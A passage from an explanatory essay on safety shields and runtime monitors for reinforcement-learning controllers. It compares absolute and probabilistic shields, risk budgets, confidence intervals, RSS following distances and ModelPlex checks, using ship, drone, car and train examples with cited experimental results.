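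To recognise emergencies, their shield uses set-based prediction, which computes every position that the other ship could reach. Under the model's assumptions, the other ship never exceeds 10 metres per second (about 19 knots) or accelerates at more than 0.045 metres per second squared. Within the three-minute prediction period, the other ship can therefore end up at most about 730 metres from where its present course and speed would take it. An emergency begins if the agent's ship, on its present course and speed, could touch the other ship at any of these positions.

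The shield then limits the agent to actions that comply with the rule in force. If no rule applies, the agent may choose any normal combination of turning rate and acceleration. A stand-on vessel may only hold its course and speed. When the agent must give way, the shield searches for manoeuvres that begin with a clear turn in the correct direction, avoid the other ship and end with the agent off the collision course. In an emergency, a separate controller takes over. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey by Krasowski, Althoff and four colleagues, calls this kind of pre-shield "action masking".

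Krasowski and Althoff compared three types of agent, training ten of each type for three million steps per agent. The baseline agent received a penalty for collisions but no information about the traffic rules. The rule-reward agent also lost points for behaviour that conflicted with COLREGS. The shielded agent had the same reward as the rule-reward agent and trained with the shield on.

The researchers generated 2,000 critical encounters by computer, using 1,400 for training and 600 for testing. A second test used 49 real encounters from recordings of ship traffic off the US coast in January 2019. In these, the agent took the place of one of the ships. The researchers also tested the first two types of agent with a shield added after training.

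| Agent | Goal reached, handcrafted / recorded | Collisions, handcrafted / recorded | Rule violations per run, handcrafted / recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 86.8% / 83.1% | 3.13% / 0.41% | 2.65 / 0.75 |
| Rule-reward | 90.7% / 84.7% | 2.85% / 0.41% | 2.24 / 0.82 |
| Baseline, shield added later | 44.0% / 78.3% | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Rule-reward, shield added later | 47.6% / 82.4% | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
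| Trained with shield | 86.3% / 78.2% | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The results support the argument against penalties. The rule-reward agent, which lost points for unlawful behaviour, broke the rules barely less often than the baseline in the handcrafted encounters and slightly more often in the recorded ones. The shielded agent broke no rules, but it reached its goal 4.4 percentage points less often than the rule-reward agent in the handcrafted encounters, and its runs averaged 647 seconds instead of 544.

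Adding a shield after training did much more harm in the handcrafted encounters, where it roughly halved the success rate. Krasowski and Althoff think the shield led these agents into situations they had rarely or never met in training. In the recorded encounters, which were less critical, the differences in success between the three shielded agents were not statistically significant.

### What the zeros depend on

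The absence of rule violations is proved for every encounter that satisfies the proof's assumptions, but the absence of collisions was only observed. COLREGS do not define what it means to minimise the risk of collision, so Krasowski and Althoff had no formal requirement to verify the emergency controller against. That controller was in charge for 6.18 per cent of the shielded agent's time steps in the handcrafted tests.

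The handcrafted tests still provide good evidence that the whole system prevents collisions in simulation. Ten agents of each type sailed 600 encounters each. The rule-reward agents collided in 2.85 per cent of theirs, or about 170 times, while the shielded agents had no collisions. The recorded tests provide little evidence about collisions, because 0.41 per cent is only two collisions in 490 runs, and a difference between two and zero could easily be chance.

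The proof about the rules assumes that:

- two engine-powered ships meet on the open sea, with no obstacles or special traffic zones;
- the agent's ship moves exactly as its equations of motion predict;
- the agent's sensors report the other ship's position, course and speed without error;
- no collision rule applies at the start.

The restriction to two ships reflects a gap in the law, since COLREGS can impose conflicting duties when three ships meet. The assumption about sensors is harder to defend at sea, because small position errors undid much of the benefit of the robot-arm filter that Bolla tested. Emergency detection also assumes limits on the other ship's speed and acceleration. A ship that can exceed 10 metres per second falls outside the model, and the shield may recognise the danger too late.

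The shield accounts for all possible movements of the other ship only when checking for an emergency. When it plans how to give way, it assumes the other ship will hold its course and speed. The tests did not include a hostile ship like the second drone. In the handcrafted encounters, the other ship held a nearly constant course and speed, and in the recorded ones it repeated its historical route regardless of what the agent did.

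Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of shielding, but argue that it is unavoidable. If the permitted actions depend on the state of the environment, nobody can identify them without some knowledge of how the environment behaves. The model can be coarse and cover only what matters for the rule. The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* treats provably safe methods as inapplicable where no safety model is available. Absolute enforcement can therefore be defended where engineers can justify the system's limits, such as a ship's maximum acceleration.

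### When no action is safe

Worst-case reasoning can forbid everything. Consider the plain rule that the drone must stay out of column 5. If the designer adds the two-cell gust to the model, a drone flying west moves one cell per step, but the gust can push it back two. The adversary can apply the gust at every step, so it can drive the drone into the zone from any column. The backward computation marks column 4 as unsafe, then column 3, and continues until no safe cell remains, however wide the map is.

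The danger behind this result may be negligible, but an absolute shield cannot take its probability into account. It would take at least three two-cell gusts to push a drone from column 2 into the zone while it flies west. The 20,000 uneventful moves give an upper limit of one such gust in 6,700 moves. If gusts came independently at that rate, the chance of three in a row would be about three in a trillion.

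Defenders can reply that the designer learns of the problem before the drone takes off. Könighofer and colleagues note that computing a shield is formally impossible if no safe action exists, and that the practical solution is to lower the safety requirement where possible. An operator cannot lower a legal requirement, but can sometimes change the system. A drone that flies two cells per step could hold its position against the two-cell gust, and the backward computation would then find safe cells again. The operator could also fly only on calm days, though the guarantee would then depend on the weather forecast. If the drone still has no permitted action, it can only use its fallback, and the absolute guarantee no longer applies.

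A second reply is to assume less danger in normal operation and keep worst-case prediction for emergencies, as Krasowski and Althoff do. If a ship had to give way to every movement another ship could make, it would often have to manoeuvre when COLREGS require it to hold its course. With the weaker assumptions, the guarantee covers compliance with the formal rules but not the absence of collisions. Krasowski and Althoff also had to tune the time limits by hand so that the ship could satisfy all the rules, and they leave a proof that it always can to future work.

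A shield can also leave the agent with a safe action that achieves nothing. Jin and colleagues trained an agent to cross a small grid and then placed new obstacles on its route. A simple shield that replaced every unsafe move with "stop" prevented a collision, but the agent stood in front of the obstacle forever. Their shield simulates the next few steps, including its own interventions, to choose among the safe actions. With one step of lookahead, the agent found a way round and needed about 6 per cent more steps than the shortest safe route. With no lookahead, the agent was still going in circles after 30 steps.

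This solves the problem for fixed obstacles. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that safe and efficient behaviour is much harder to find when obstacles move, because a worst-case prediction soon covers most of the grid.

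## The case for stating a probability

If gusts can push a drone back two cells, an absolute shield classifies no cell as safe, even if the probability of three such gusts in a row is three in a trillion. Nils Jansen, Sebastian Junges, Francesco Belardinelli, Alessandro Abate and their colleagues, who work on formal verification and machine learning, build shields that account for such probabilities and quantify the guarantee.

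Könighofer and colleagues give the example of sensors and actuators, which rarely fail but can cause a catastrophe when they do. A probabilistic model lets them fail occasionally, and the shield keeps the resulting risk low. A model in which they never fail is too optimistic, while a worst-case model, in which they can fail at every step, is too pessimistic to be useful.

### The risk of a single action

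A probabilistic shield permits an action if its lowest achievable risk, meaning the risk if the drone flies as safely as possible afterward, is at most a threshold ε.

Let xₕ(s) be the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps from state s. It is 1 if s is already unsafe. With no steps left, it is 0 for every other state. For longer horizons, the designer calculates

xₕ(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · xₕ₋₁(s′),

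where the sum runs over all next states s′, and then sets xₕ(s) to the smallest xₕ(s, a) over all actions a. This is dynamic programming: the designer solves the problem for one step, uses the result to solve it for two, and so on up to h. The work grows in proportion to the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon.

As a simple case, suppose the drone meets a two-cell gust in one move out of 6,700, the upper limit estimated from the 20,000 uneventful moves, and never meets the ordinary one-cell gusts. The no-fly zone begins at column 5. The table gives the risk of entering it within three steps for each first move.

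| Position | West | North or south | East |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column 2 | 1 in 300 billion | 1 in 45 million | 1 in 6,700 |
| Column 3 | 1 in 45 million | 1 in 6,700 | 1 in 3,350 |
| Column 4 | 1 in 6,700 | 1 in 3,350 | Certain |

With ε set at 1 in 5,000, the shield permits every move in column 2, every move except east in column 3, and only west in column 4, whereas the absolute shield could not permit any move.

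Könighofer and colleagues suggest setting the horizon to the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time that a safety procedure takes. A horizon that is too short can hide the danger. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) simulated an agent that chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, each 100 steps long. With a threshold of 5 per cent and a horizon of 75 steps or fewer, the shield let the agent take the risky road, and 40.1 per cent of its journeys ended in a safety violation. With a horizon of 100 steps or more, none did.

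### The windy grid

Könighofer and colleagues tested probabilistic shields in their wind simulation, where each cell has its own wind direction. They used a horizon of 20 steps and set ε to 0, 0.03 or 0.05.

The shield with ε = 0 forced the long detour described earlier. The other two shields let the drone fly between the buildings but kept it slightly further from the walls than the unshielded agent flew. Agents with these two shields learned faster and earned a higher reward than both the unshielded agent and the agent that could take no risk. Lower thresholds led to fewer collisions during training.

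In this example, accepting a small risk made the drone more useful, and the shield still prevented many collisions. But the experiment covers only one map, and the number of collisions during training does not measure how likely a finished policy is to crash on a single flight. Setting ε = 0.05 also does not limit that probability to 5 per cent, because the shield applies the threshold separately at every step.

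### How a 10 per cent limit permits a 34 per cent risk

Könighofer and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that takes four steps. At each step it chooses between action A, which is safe, and action B, which has a 10 per cent chance of leading to a bad state. The probability of reaching a bad state within the four steps must not exceed 10 per cent, so the agent may take B at most once.

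At the first step, the shield checks whether the agent could still keep the risk within 10 per cent after choosing B. It could, by choosing A from then on, so the shield permits B. At the second step, the shield makes the same calculation without counting the risk already taken, and permits B again. An agent that chooses B all four times reaches a bad state with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent.

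Changing the threshold ε does not let the agent take B exactly once. The shield never permits B if ε is below 10 per cent, and permits it every time if ε is 10 per cent or more.

Könighofer and colleagues accept this drawback. They argue that a shield that tracks earlier risks is harder to compute and blocks actions because of dangers the agent has already escaped. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* uses the same action-by-action test. Its sample code sets a threshold of 0.05 over 15 steps, which a user could easily mistake for a limit on the whole run. If no action passes the test, the software permits the least risky ones, however risky they are.

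### Carrying the budget forward

The solution is to keep track of how much of the budget remains. In the shield by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, a group that includes Abate and Belardinelli, the agent chooses an action and also divides its remaining budget among the possible next states. It must follow two rules:

- The average of the new budgets, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, must not exceed the current budget.
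- Each state must receive at least the lowest risk achievable from it. A state in which the agent has already broken the rule therefore needs a budget of 1.

In the four-step example, the agent starts with a budget of 0.1. If it chooses B, the bad state has probability 0.1 and needs a budget of 1, which uses 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 and leaves nothing for the good outcome, so the agent must choose A from then on. If it chooses A first, it keeps the whole budget and can choose B later. The total risk never exceeds 10 per cent.

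The shield can also handle budgets that do not correspond to a whole number of risky actions. With a budget of 0.15, choosing B at the first step leaves 0.05. The good outcome has probability 0.9, so if it occurs, the agent continues with a budget of 0.05 / 0.9, or about 0.056. That is too little to choose B again with certainty, but the agent can choose it with probability 0.56. Its total risk is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.056, or about 0.15.

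This method works because the expected budget never increases. The budget is 1 in every state where the agent has broken the rule, so the probability of being in such a state cannot exceed the expected budget, which is at most the starting budget. The shield restricts agents that took a risk and escaped, and Könighofer and colleagues object to this. But a limit on the whole flight requires the restriction, because the probability before take-off includes the flights on which the first risk went wrong.

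Budgets have a disadvantage that absolute shields avoid. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that moves to one of two states with equal probability. In each state, one action is harmless and the other certainly breaks the rule. If the limit on the probability of breaking the rule is 50 per cent, an agent may take the rule-breaking action in one state but not in both. When the agent attempts it in the first state, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the second. Permitting the action may help an agent that breaks the rule every time, while blocking it may interfere with an agent that keeps to the limit.

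Heck and colleagues prove that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, some environments have no shield that can both keep every agent within the limit and never interfere with a safe agent. Absolute shields can do both. The budget shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoids this problem by requiring more information from the agent. The agent must divide its budget before the random move, for example by giving 1 to the first state and 0 to the second, and then keep to that division.

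Heck and colleagues propose another solution, which does not require such a declaration. Their shield first permits only the safest actions. It then goes through logged choices one at a time and adds each to the permitted set if even the worst agent that the enlarged set allows would stay within the limit. They tested it on a simulated delivery drone, using an agent that maximised reward and ignored safety. Without a shield, this agent broke the safety rule with a probability of 24 per cent.

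| Limit | Risk with the shield | Share of the agent's choices allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (absolute shield) | 0 | 21% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 22% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 26% |
| 20% | 20.0% | 66% |

The shields stayed within their limits, but limits of 1 and 5 per cent gave this agent little extra freedom. A more cautious agent gained more. With a limit of 1 per cent, the shield allowed 83 per cent of its choices, up from 55 per cent. Heck and colleagues also tested a shield that blocks actions based only on how much riskier they are than the safest alternative. In a power-management task with a limit of 1 per cent, this shield blocked nothing, and the reward-maximising agent broke the rule with probability 47.9 per cent.

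### When the probabilities are estimates

All these calculations use the model's probabilities, which engineers usually have to estimate. Suppose gusts actually occur in 5 per cent of moves, and engineers record 100 moves. There is a 12 per cent chance that they see two gusts or fewer. If they see two, their best estimate is 2 per cent, and a shield with a limit of 3 per cent will let the drone fly one step north along column 4, even though the real risk of that step is 5 per cent.

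Hamel-De le Court and colleagues replace the single estimate with a confidence interval, a range calculated to contain the true value with a chosen probability. They use the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is exact for counts of this kind. Two gusts in 100 moves give a 95 per cent interval from 0.2 to 7.0 per cent. With 1,000 gusts in 20,000 moves, the interval is much narrower, about 4.7 to 5.3 per cent.

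They then compute the shield as a game in which the agent chooses an action and an adversary chooses the probabilities of the next states. The adversary may pick any values inside the intervals, as long as they add up to 1, and may change them at every step. In the example, the adversary would choose a 7.0 per cent chance of a gust, and a shield with a 3 per cent limit would block the northward move. An absolute shield is also computed against an adversary, but one that decides whether a gust comes, not just how likely it is.

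The budget rules stay the same, except that the weighted average must stay within the current budget for every choice the adversary could make. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the shield is sound, meaning that every agent that obeys it keeps the total risk within the budget against every adversary. If the true probabilities lie inside the intervals, they are one of the adversary's options, so the guarantee also holds in the real environment. Under further assumptions, they also prove that the shield is close to optimal for its intervals: for every policy that stays within the budget against all adversaries, the shield permits a policy that earns almost as much reward.

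They tested the method on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs and the game Pacman. They drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for each pair of state and action and compared four shields:

- one computed from the true probabilities;
- one computed from point estimates, treated as exact;
- a robust shield that knew which transitions exist but not their probabilities;
- a robust shield that had to find the transitions itself, given a minimum probability p_min.

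The robust shields met the required safety level, while the shield based on point estimates often missed it unless it had many samples. The point-estimate shield still often earned a high reward, particularly in Pacman. With few samples, the robust shields were overcautious and earned less, and in one version of Pacman the smallest samples left too much uncertainty to build a robust shield. As the number of samples grew, the robust shields' reward approached that of the shield built with the true probabilities.

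Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, averaged over three random seeds, so a single violation changes the result for one seed by almost 7 percentage points. This is too few episodes to confirm that the risk stays below a small limit. The experiment is better evidence that point estimates fail, because detecting a large excess of violations takes far fewer episodes than ruling out a small one.

### Two layers of guarantee

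A robust shield comes with two numbers, as in "with 95 per cent confidence, the risk per flight is at most 1 per cent". The 1 per cent is the budget, and the 95 per cent describes the method used to build the intervals. If engineers repeated the whole process many times with fresh data, at least 95 per cent of the resulting sets of intervals would contain all the true probabilities.

Before anyone collects the data, the chance that the procedure leads to a violation on a given flight is therefore at most 5 + 1 = 6 per cent. Over 1,000 flights, the expected number of violations is at most 60, but this figure averages over two cases. If the intervals contain the true probabilities, the expected number is at most 10. If they do not, the guarantee sets no limit, and the number could be much higher.

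More flights do not average out the uncertainty about the intervals. The wind varies from flight to flight, but engineers collected the data once, and every flight uses the same intervals. Over many flights, the share with violations approaches the true risk under this shield, whether that is 0.5 per cent or 30 per cent. The same happens when a fleet shares one faulty model.

However, more flights can reveal that the intervals were wrong. If the true risk is at most 1 per cent per flight and flights are independent, the chance of 30 or more violations in 1,000 flights is below one in a million. An operator who counts 30 should conclude that the guarantee does not hold and rebuild the model.

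Engineers can also strengthen the first number before the first flight, and this is surprisingly cheap. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build their intervals with Hoeffding's inequality, which extends the interval on each side of the estimate by

√(ln(2/τ) / 2N),

where N is the number of samples and τ is the permitted chance of error for one transition. The 50-cell grid has 10,000 conceivable transitions, so an overall error of 5 per cent allows τ = 5 × 10⁻⁶ for each. Reducing the overall error to 0.1 per cent reduces τ to 10⁻⁷. To keep the intervals equally wide, the engineers need only about 30 per cent more data, although the permitted chance of error is 50 times smaller.

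This calculation accounts only for the chance that the sample is unrepresentative. Galesloot and colleagues assume that the engineers already know which transitions exist and which states are unsafe. If the engineers are wrong about either, the true confidence may be far below the stated 99.9 per cent.

### Learning the probabilities during training

Brorholt, Jansen and colleagues developed an adaptive shield for agents that have to start without any data. The designer supplies the list of possible transitions, and the system estimates their probabilities while the agent trains. In the standard setting, it updates the estimates and recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes.

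A cautious shield can prevent the system from collecting the data it needs. At first almost every action looks unsafe because the intervals are wide. The shield cannot distinguish an action known to be dangerous from one the agent has not tried, and if the agent never tries an action, the interval for that action never narrows. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent pick a random action in 5 per cent of steps, even if the shield would block it. In two of their five simulated environments, agents without this exception missed routes with higher rewards.

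The shield does not stop these random actions from breaking the rule during training. After training, the guarantee depends on how the system estimated the probabilities. Brorholt and colleagues compared three methods, and only the one that uses Hoeffding intervals comes with a stated confidence. Their default method lacks one, but it needs less data and produces narrower intervals. The shield also does not account for past risks, so even correct intervals do not limit the risk of a whole run.

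With the default settings and a threshold of 5 per cent, the final policy broke the rule in about 4 per cent of episodes in an environment where the agent collects rewards close to a gravity well, compared with 99 per cent for an agent trained without a shield. With the same settings and threshold, the figure was about 8 per cent in an aircraft collision-avoidance task, which is above the threshold. In that task, the system often found no action that met the threshold and fell back on those closest to the safest available.

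*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) presents a method, ProSh, that works without an explicit environment model. ProSh also carries a budget forward, but it uses a neural network called a critic to estimate how much future cost each action will cause. The budget limits the expected cost, with later costs counting for less, rather than the probability of a violation. An expected cost of 0.1 could mean one violation of cost 1 in every ten runs, or one of cost 10 in every hundred.

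They prove that the expected cost is at most the starting budget plus 2Δ/(1 − γ), where Δ is the critic's largest error over all states and actions, and γ is the factor by which costs shrink with each step of delay. With γ = 0.99 and Δ = 0.05, the extra term is 10, as large as the cost limit in several of their experiments. The guarantee is useful only if someone can show that Δ is very small, which is difficult without a model to compare the critic with.

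In six simulated robot tasks, ProSh did better than this bound suggests. Its average cost stayed below the limit apart from occasional small violations, while most competing methods exceeded the limit in several tasks. These results come from three runs per task and do not provide the missing bound on Δ.

### Does a budget license violations?

Suppose the law forbids every flight into the no-fly zone, and an operator sets a risk budget of 1 per cent per flight. A critic could object that the operator has planned for one illegal entry in every hundred flights and has replaced the prohibition with a permitted rate of violation.

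Defenders of stated probabilities can reply that the risk exists whether or not anyone states it. An absolute shield can fail whenever its model does not cover the flight, so it too has a probability of failure, which nobody has calculated. An operator who reports a 1 per cent risk may therefore be running a safer system than one who reports zero.

The reply is correct about risks that come from model error, but a budget can also add risk. In the drone experiment by Heck and colleagues, the reward-maximising agent used its entire budget at every limit they tested. It broke the rule with probability 1 per cent under a 1 per cent limit and 20 per cent under a 20 per cent limit. Under an absolute shield, it broke the rule with probability zero in the same model. Model error would add to the risk in both cases. Könighofer and colleagues mention as an advantage that a shield can relax its threshold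 as the agent becomes more proficient. If the threshold stands for a legal rule, relaxing it means accepting more violations in return for better performance.

The objection is therefore strongest against budgets that let the agent trade violations for reward, and it does not apply to simply reporting a probability. An operator can set the budget to zero, which gives an absolute shield, and still report the confidence in the model behind it. This is possible for the drone that faces only one-cell gusts, because it has a route with no risk in the model. The drone that faces two-cell gusts has no such route, so its operator must either accept a budget above zero, if the law allows one, or keep the drone on the ground.

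## The case for proving safety within checked conditions

An operator who keeps the probability budget at zero still has to ask whether the environment model currently holds. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) addresses this question by dividing the conditions that a self-driving car may meet into small regions and proving safety in each one. The only uncertainty left is whether the car has chosen the right region. Each proof is absolute under its stated condition, which the car checks while it drives.

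Koopman and colleagues chose this design because they disliked two alternatives. They argue that putting probability distributions into the safety equations would give up much of the benefit of having a proof, and that calling a value the worst case when it is only probably the worst "simply buries the problem".

### A safe following distance

Their example comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical driving rules that researchers at Mobileye and Intel introduced in 2017, partly to settle who is liable for a crash. One rule requires a car to stay far enough behind the car in front to stop in time if that car brakes abruptly. The minimum distance is

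d = max{0, v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b₁) − v₂²/(2b₂)},

where

- v₁ is the speed of the rear car, which the system controls, and v₂ is the speed of the front car;
- ρ is the response time before the rear car starts to brake;
- a is the highest acceleration of the rear car, which may still be speeding up during the response time;
- b₁ is the lowest braking rate that the rear car can count on;
- b₂ is the highest braking rate that the front car can reach.

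The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the front car's braking distance.

Koopman and colleagues calculate the required gap, d, for two cars travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), with a response time of half a second and an acceleration of up to 0.3g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the rear car can brake at 0.6g or more on a good surface and the front car at no more than 1g, d is 12.5 + 0.4 + 59.5 − 31.9 = 40.5 metres. If the rear car is on ice and its guaranteed braking is only 0.05g, its braking distance rises from 59.5 to 714.3 metres, and d rises to 695.3 metres.

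A car that always kept a following distance of 695 metres would be safe on ice but would frustrate the drivers behind it on a dry summer day. Koopman and colleagues therefore calculate a separate distance for each of 42 combinations of braking ranges. They call each combination a micro operational design domain. The car moves from one domain to another as its estimate of the conditions changes. If events force it outside all the defined domains, it switches to a defensive behaviour, usually stopping.

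The regions also make some assumptions easy to drop. The 40.5-metre gap depends on the front car braking at no more than 1g, which fails if, say, a boulder falls in front of it. Allowing for the front car to stop instantly removes the last term and increases the required gap to 72.4 metres. An engineer can then decide whether the added protection justifies the extra 32 metres.

### When the car picks the wrong region

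Suppose the rear car keeps the 40.5-metre gap for a good surface, but the road under its tyres is worse than assumed. The front car brakes at 1g and stops. The table shows how fast the rear car hits the front car, calculated with the same formulas of motion and assuming that the rear car holds its speed during the half-second response time.

| Actual braking rate of the rear car | Gap it needed | Speed at impact |
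|---|---|---|
| 0.6g | 40.5 m | No collision |
| 0.5g | 52.4 m | 22 km/h |
| 0.3g | 100.1 m | 59 km/h |
| 0.05g | 695.3 m | 86 km/h |

Mistaking ice for a good surface removes nearly all the protection, since the car hits the obstacle almost as fast as it was travelling. Even an error of one region can cause a crash. The theorem for the good surface is still true, but it doesn't apply to a car on a different surface.

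If the formula and the other measurements are right, the probability of a violation is therefore at most the probability that the car is in the wrong region. For example, a car that encounters ice 50 times in a winter and fails to detect it one time in a thousand has about a 5 per cent chance of driving in the wrong region at least once that winter. The chance of a collision is lower, because the car in front would also have to brake hard at that moment.

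Koopman and colleagues expect the objection that they are only "shuffling uncertainty around". They reply that the uncertainty is easier to work with in its new form, because the single question of whether the region is right covers both measurement and modelling errors. The car can also use indirect evidence. If the temperature is near freezing and it has recently rained, the car can switch to a region that allows for patches of ice before it detects any. If a ball rolls into the street, the car can slow down in case a child follows. Engineers can also test the worst case of each region on a real road.

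These are good reasons to make the choice of region explicit, but they do not show that the choice is reliable. Koopman and colleagues leave the mathematics of switching between regions to future work and give no error rate for the switching.

The formula itself also needed a correction, because it compares only the places where the two cars come to rest. A rear car with much better brakes could hit the front car while both are braking, even if its calculated stopping point is behind the front car's. Koopman and colleagues found such cases while preparing their table and added a condition to cover them. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, proves the original formula but assumes that the rear car brakes less hard than the front car, which excludes these cases. He takes b₁ to be the hardest comfortable braking, so the assumption is natural.

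### Switching to a trusted controller

A car needs a fallback when its safety condition is about to fail. Hasuo recommends the Simplex architecture, a design from the 1990s with three parts. An advanced controller drives most of the time and is designed for comfort, speed and fuel economy as well as safety. A baseline controller prioritises safety and is simple enough to analyse. A decision module switches to the baseline controller when the situation becomes critical, and may switch back afterwards.

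For the following-distance rule, the decision module checks whether the gap is still larger than d. If the gap is about to become too small, the baseline controller brakes. As with a shield, the proof does not need to cover the advanced controller.

Each RSS rule applies to a particular driving situation, such as two cars in one lane, and Hasuo accepts that no list of rules covers every situation. Where no rule applies, the advanced controller drives as well as it can, but without a safety guarantee. The guarantee is therefore partial, and passengers would need to know how much of their journey it covers.

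### Deriving the check from the proof

Simplex does not specify what the decision module should check. A designer might check the gap between the cars but forget to check whether the brakes are working. In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) derive the check from the safety proof, so that it includes every condition the proof relies on.

*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) illustrates why a safety proof needs a model that fits the real system. Proving that a model of a bouncing ball is safe and then renaming the file "car" does not make any car safer. ModelPlex tests during each run whether the model fits the system.

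In Mitsch and Platzer's water tank example, the controller sets the net flow into the tank, between −1 and +1 litre per second, and the model assumes that the water level changes at exactly that rate. Suppose the tank holds 100 litres and the controller acts at least once per second. In the model, the tank cannot overflow if the controller never chooses a flow that would fill it before the next decision. At 99.6 litres, for instance, it may choose at most 0.4 litres per second.

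ModelPlex turns this proof into two kinds of test. Before each action, a controller monitor checks whether the chosen flow is within the limit. Afterwards, a model monitor checks whether the new water level is possible under the model. If the tank held 95 litres and the controller chose a flow of +0.5, it should hold 95.5 one second later. A reading of 96.2 means water is coming in from somewhere else, so the proof no longer applies and the monitor triggers a fallback such as draining the tank.

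The proof shows that every state the model can reach from a safe start is safe, and the test shows that the model can get from the previous state to the present one. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which verifies RSS controllers and uses ModelPlex to connect them to real driving, explains that the present state is therefore safe. A reading of 95.5 litres is enough to show that a tank has not overflowed. The test is useful because it shows that the controller's next decision also starts from a state that the proof covers.

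### Learning within checked conditions

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), Nathan Fulton and André Platzer applied these monitors to reinforcement learning. While observations fit the model, the agent may choose only actions covered by the safety proof. If they stop fitting, the agent stops pursuing efficiency and tries to return to conditions the model describes. In a later version, the agent starts with several possible models and discards those that its observations contradict.

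*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) goes further by putting unknown quantities into the proof itself. One of its examples is a train that must stop before a certain point on a track of unknown slope. A train travelling at speed v with braking rate b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. At 20 metres per second, with a braking rate of 1 metre per second squared, that is 200 metres on level track. The shield has to allow 400 metres if the slope might cancel half of the braking, but only about 222 metres if measurements show that it cancels at most a tenth.

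The designer proves in advance that the shield is safe for any slope within whatever bounds it receives. During the journey, the system narrows the bounds with noisy measurements. Each statistical estimate has a small chance of being wrong, and the system deducts that chance from a fixed safety budget. Once the budget is used up, the shield keeps using the last bounds. The system also makes the agent choose which measurements to use before seeing them, since it could otherwise pick the ones that make the track look flattest.

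Feng and colleagues prove that the train stays safe for the whole run with probability at least one minus the budget. In simulation, they compared their method with an agent that has no shield and an agent whose shield never narrows its bounds. The table shows averages over three training runs per agent.

| Task | Crashes in training without a shield | Reward without a shield | Reward with fixed bounds | Reward with adaptive bounds |
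|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 111 | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Train on varied, irregular tracks | 103 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 326 | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 987 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

No agent with a shield crashed. The adaptive shields recovered most of the reward that the fixed ones lost. In the aircraft task, the shield treats the other pilot as an adversary until there is evidence that the pilot is following the collision-avoidance rules, and then it permits gentler manoeuvres.

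The theorem applies only if the real environment matches the shield's equations for some value of the unknown quantities and the measurement noise has the stated distribution. The simulated environments met these conditions, but a real railway might not. For example, the shield for varied tracks assumes a limit on how quickly the slope can change, and that limit has to come from a survey of the track.

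*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) describes a shield that requires less knowledge of the equations. The system learns how it moves from its own experience, using a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives an uncertainty range with each prediction. The designer supplies a backup controller and a set of states that this controller can never leave. Like the filter on the F-16, the shield uses its model to simulate a handover to the backup. It simulates each action the agent proposes, followed by this handover, and allows the action only if the whole range of predictions stays within the safety limits and ends inside the backup controller's set.

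At the end of training, the shielded agents had no safety violations in any of ten simulated tasks, averaged over five runs. But they did have violations early in training, before the learned model had become accurate. The check was therefore least reliable early in training, when an untrained agent most needs it.

In the most complex task, a hopping robot with eleven state variables, the shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy never controlled the robot. The robot still earned the full reward for staying upright. Goodall attributes the constant intervention to the quality of the backup controller and the small size of its safe set. The theoretical guarantee for this task was also modest, because a permitted risk of one in 10,000 per step adds up to 10 per cent over 1,000 steps.

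Feng and colleagues criticise methods based on Gaussian processes because their guarantees rest on assumptions that are "nearly impossible to validate experimentally". A surveyor can check the assumptions that Feng and colleagues make instead, such as a maximum change of slope per metre. This helps anyone who has to justify a guarantee to a regulator, but their method requires writing the equations by hand.

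### Errors in the check, late warnings and the fallback

A monitor relies on the same sensors as the controller. According to *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018), the main theorem of ModelPlex is that the system is safe if the monitor's formula is true of the current sensor measurements and control choices. If a faulty sensor reports 95.5 litres when the tank holds 99, the formula is true of the measurement even though it is false of the actual level.

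Koopman and colleagues point out that a run of bad readings is always possible, even if designers add sensors and average their readings. Car controllers have to react so quickly that they may not have time to collect enough readings to reduce the failure rate to one in a billion per hour. The monitor's tolerance for noise is also hard to set, because it raises constant false alarms if the tolerance is too narrow and misses real departures from the model if it is too wide.

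A correct check can also come too late. A car that drives from dry road onto ice may recognise the ice at once and switch to the right region, but that region requires a gap of 695 metres and the car has only 40.5. Koopman and colleagues would have the car switch regions before it reaches a bridge that may be frozen, but this works only when there is some warning of the hazard.

In column 3, the drone's original shield allows it to fly north, and a two-cell gust would then carry it into the no-fly zone. The monitor would correctly report that the model does not allow this movement, but only after the drone had broken the rule.

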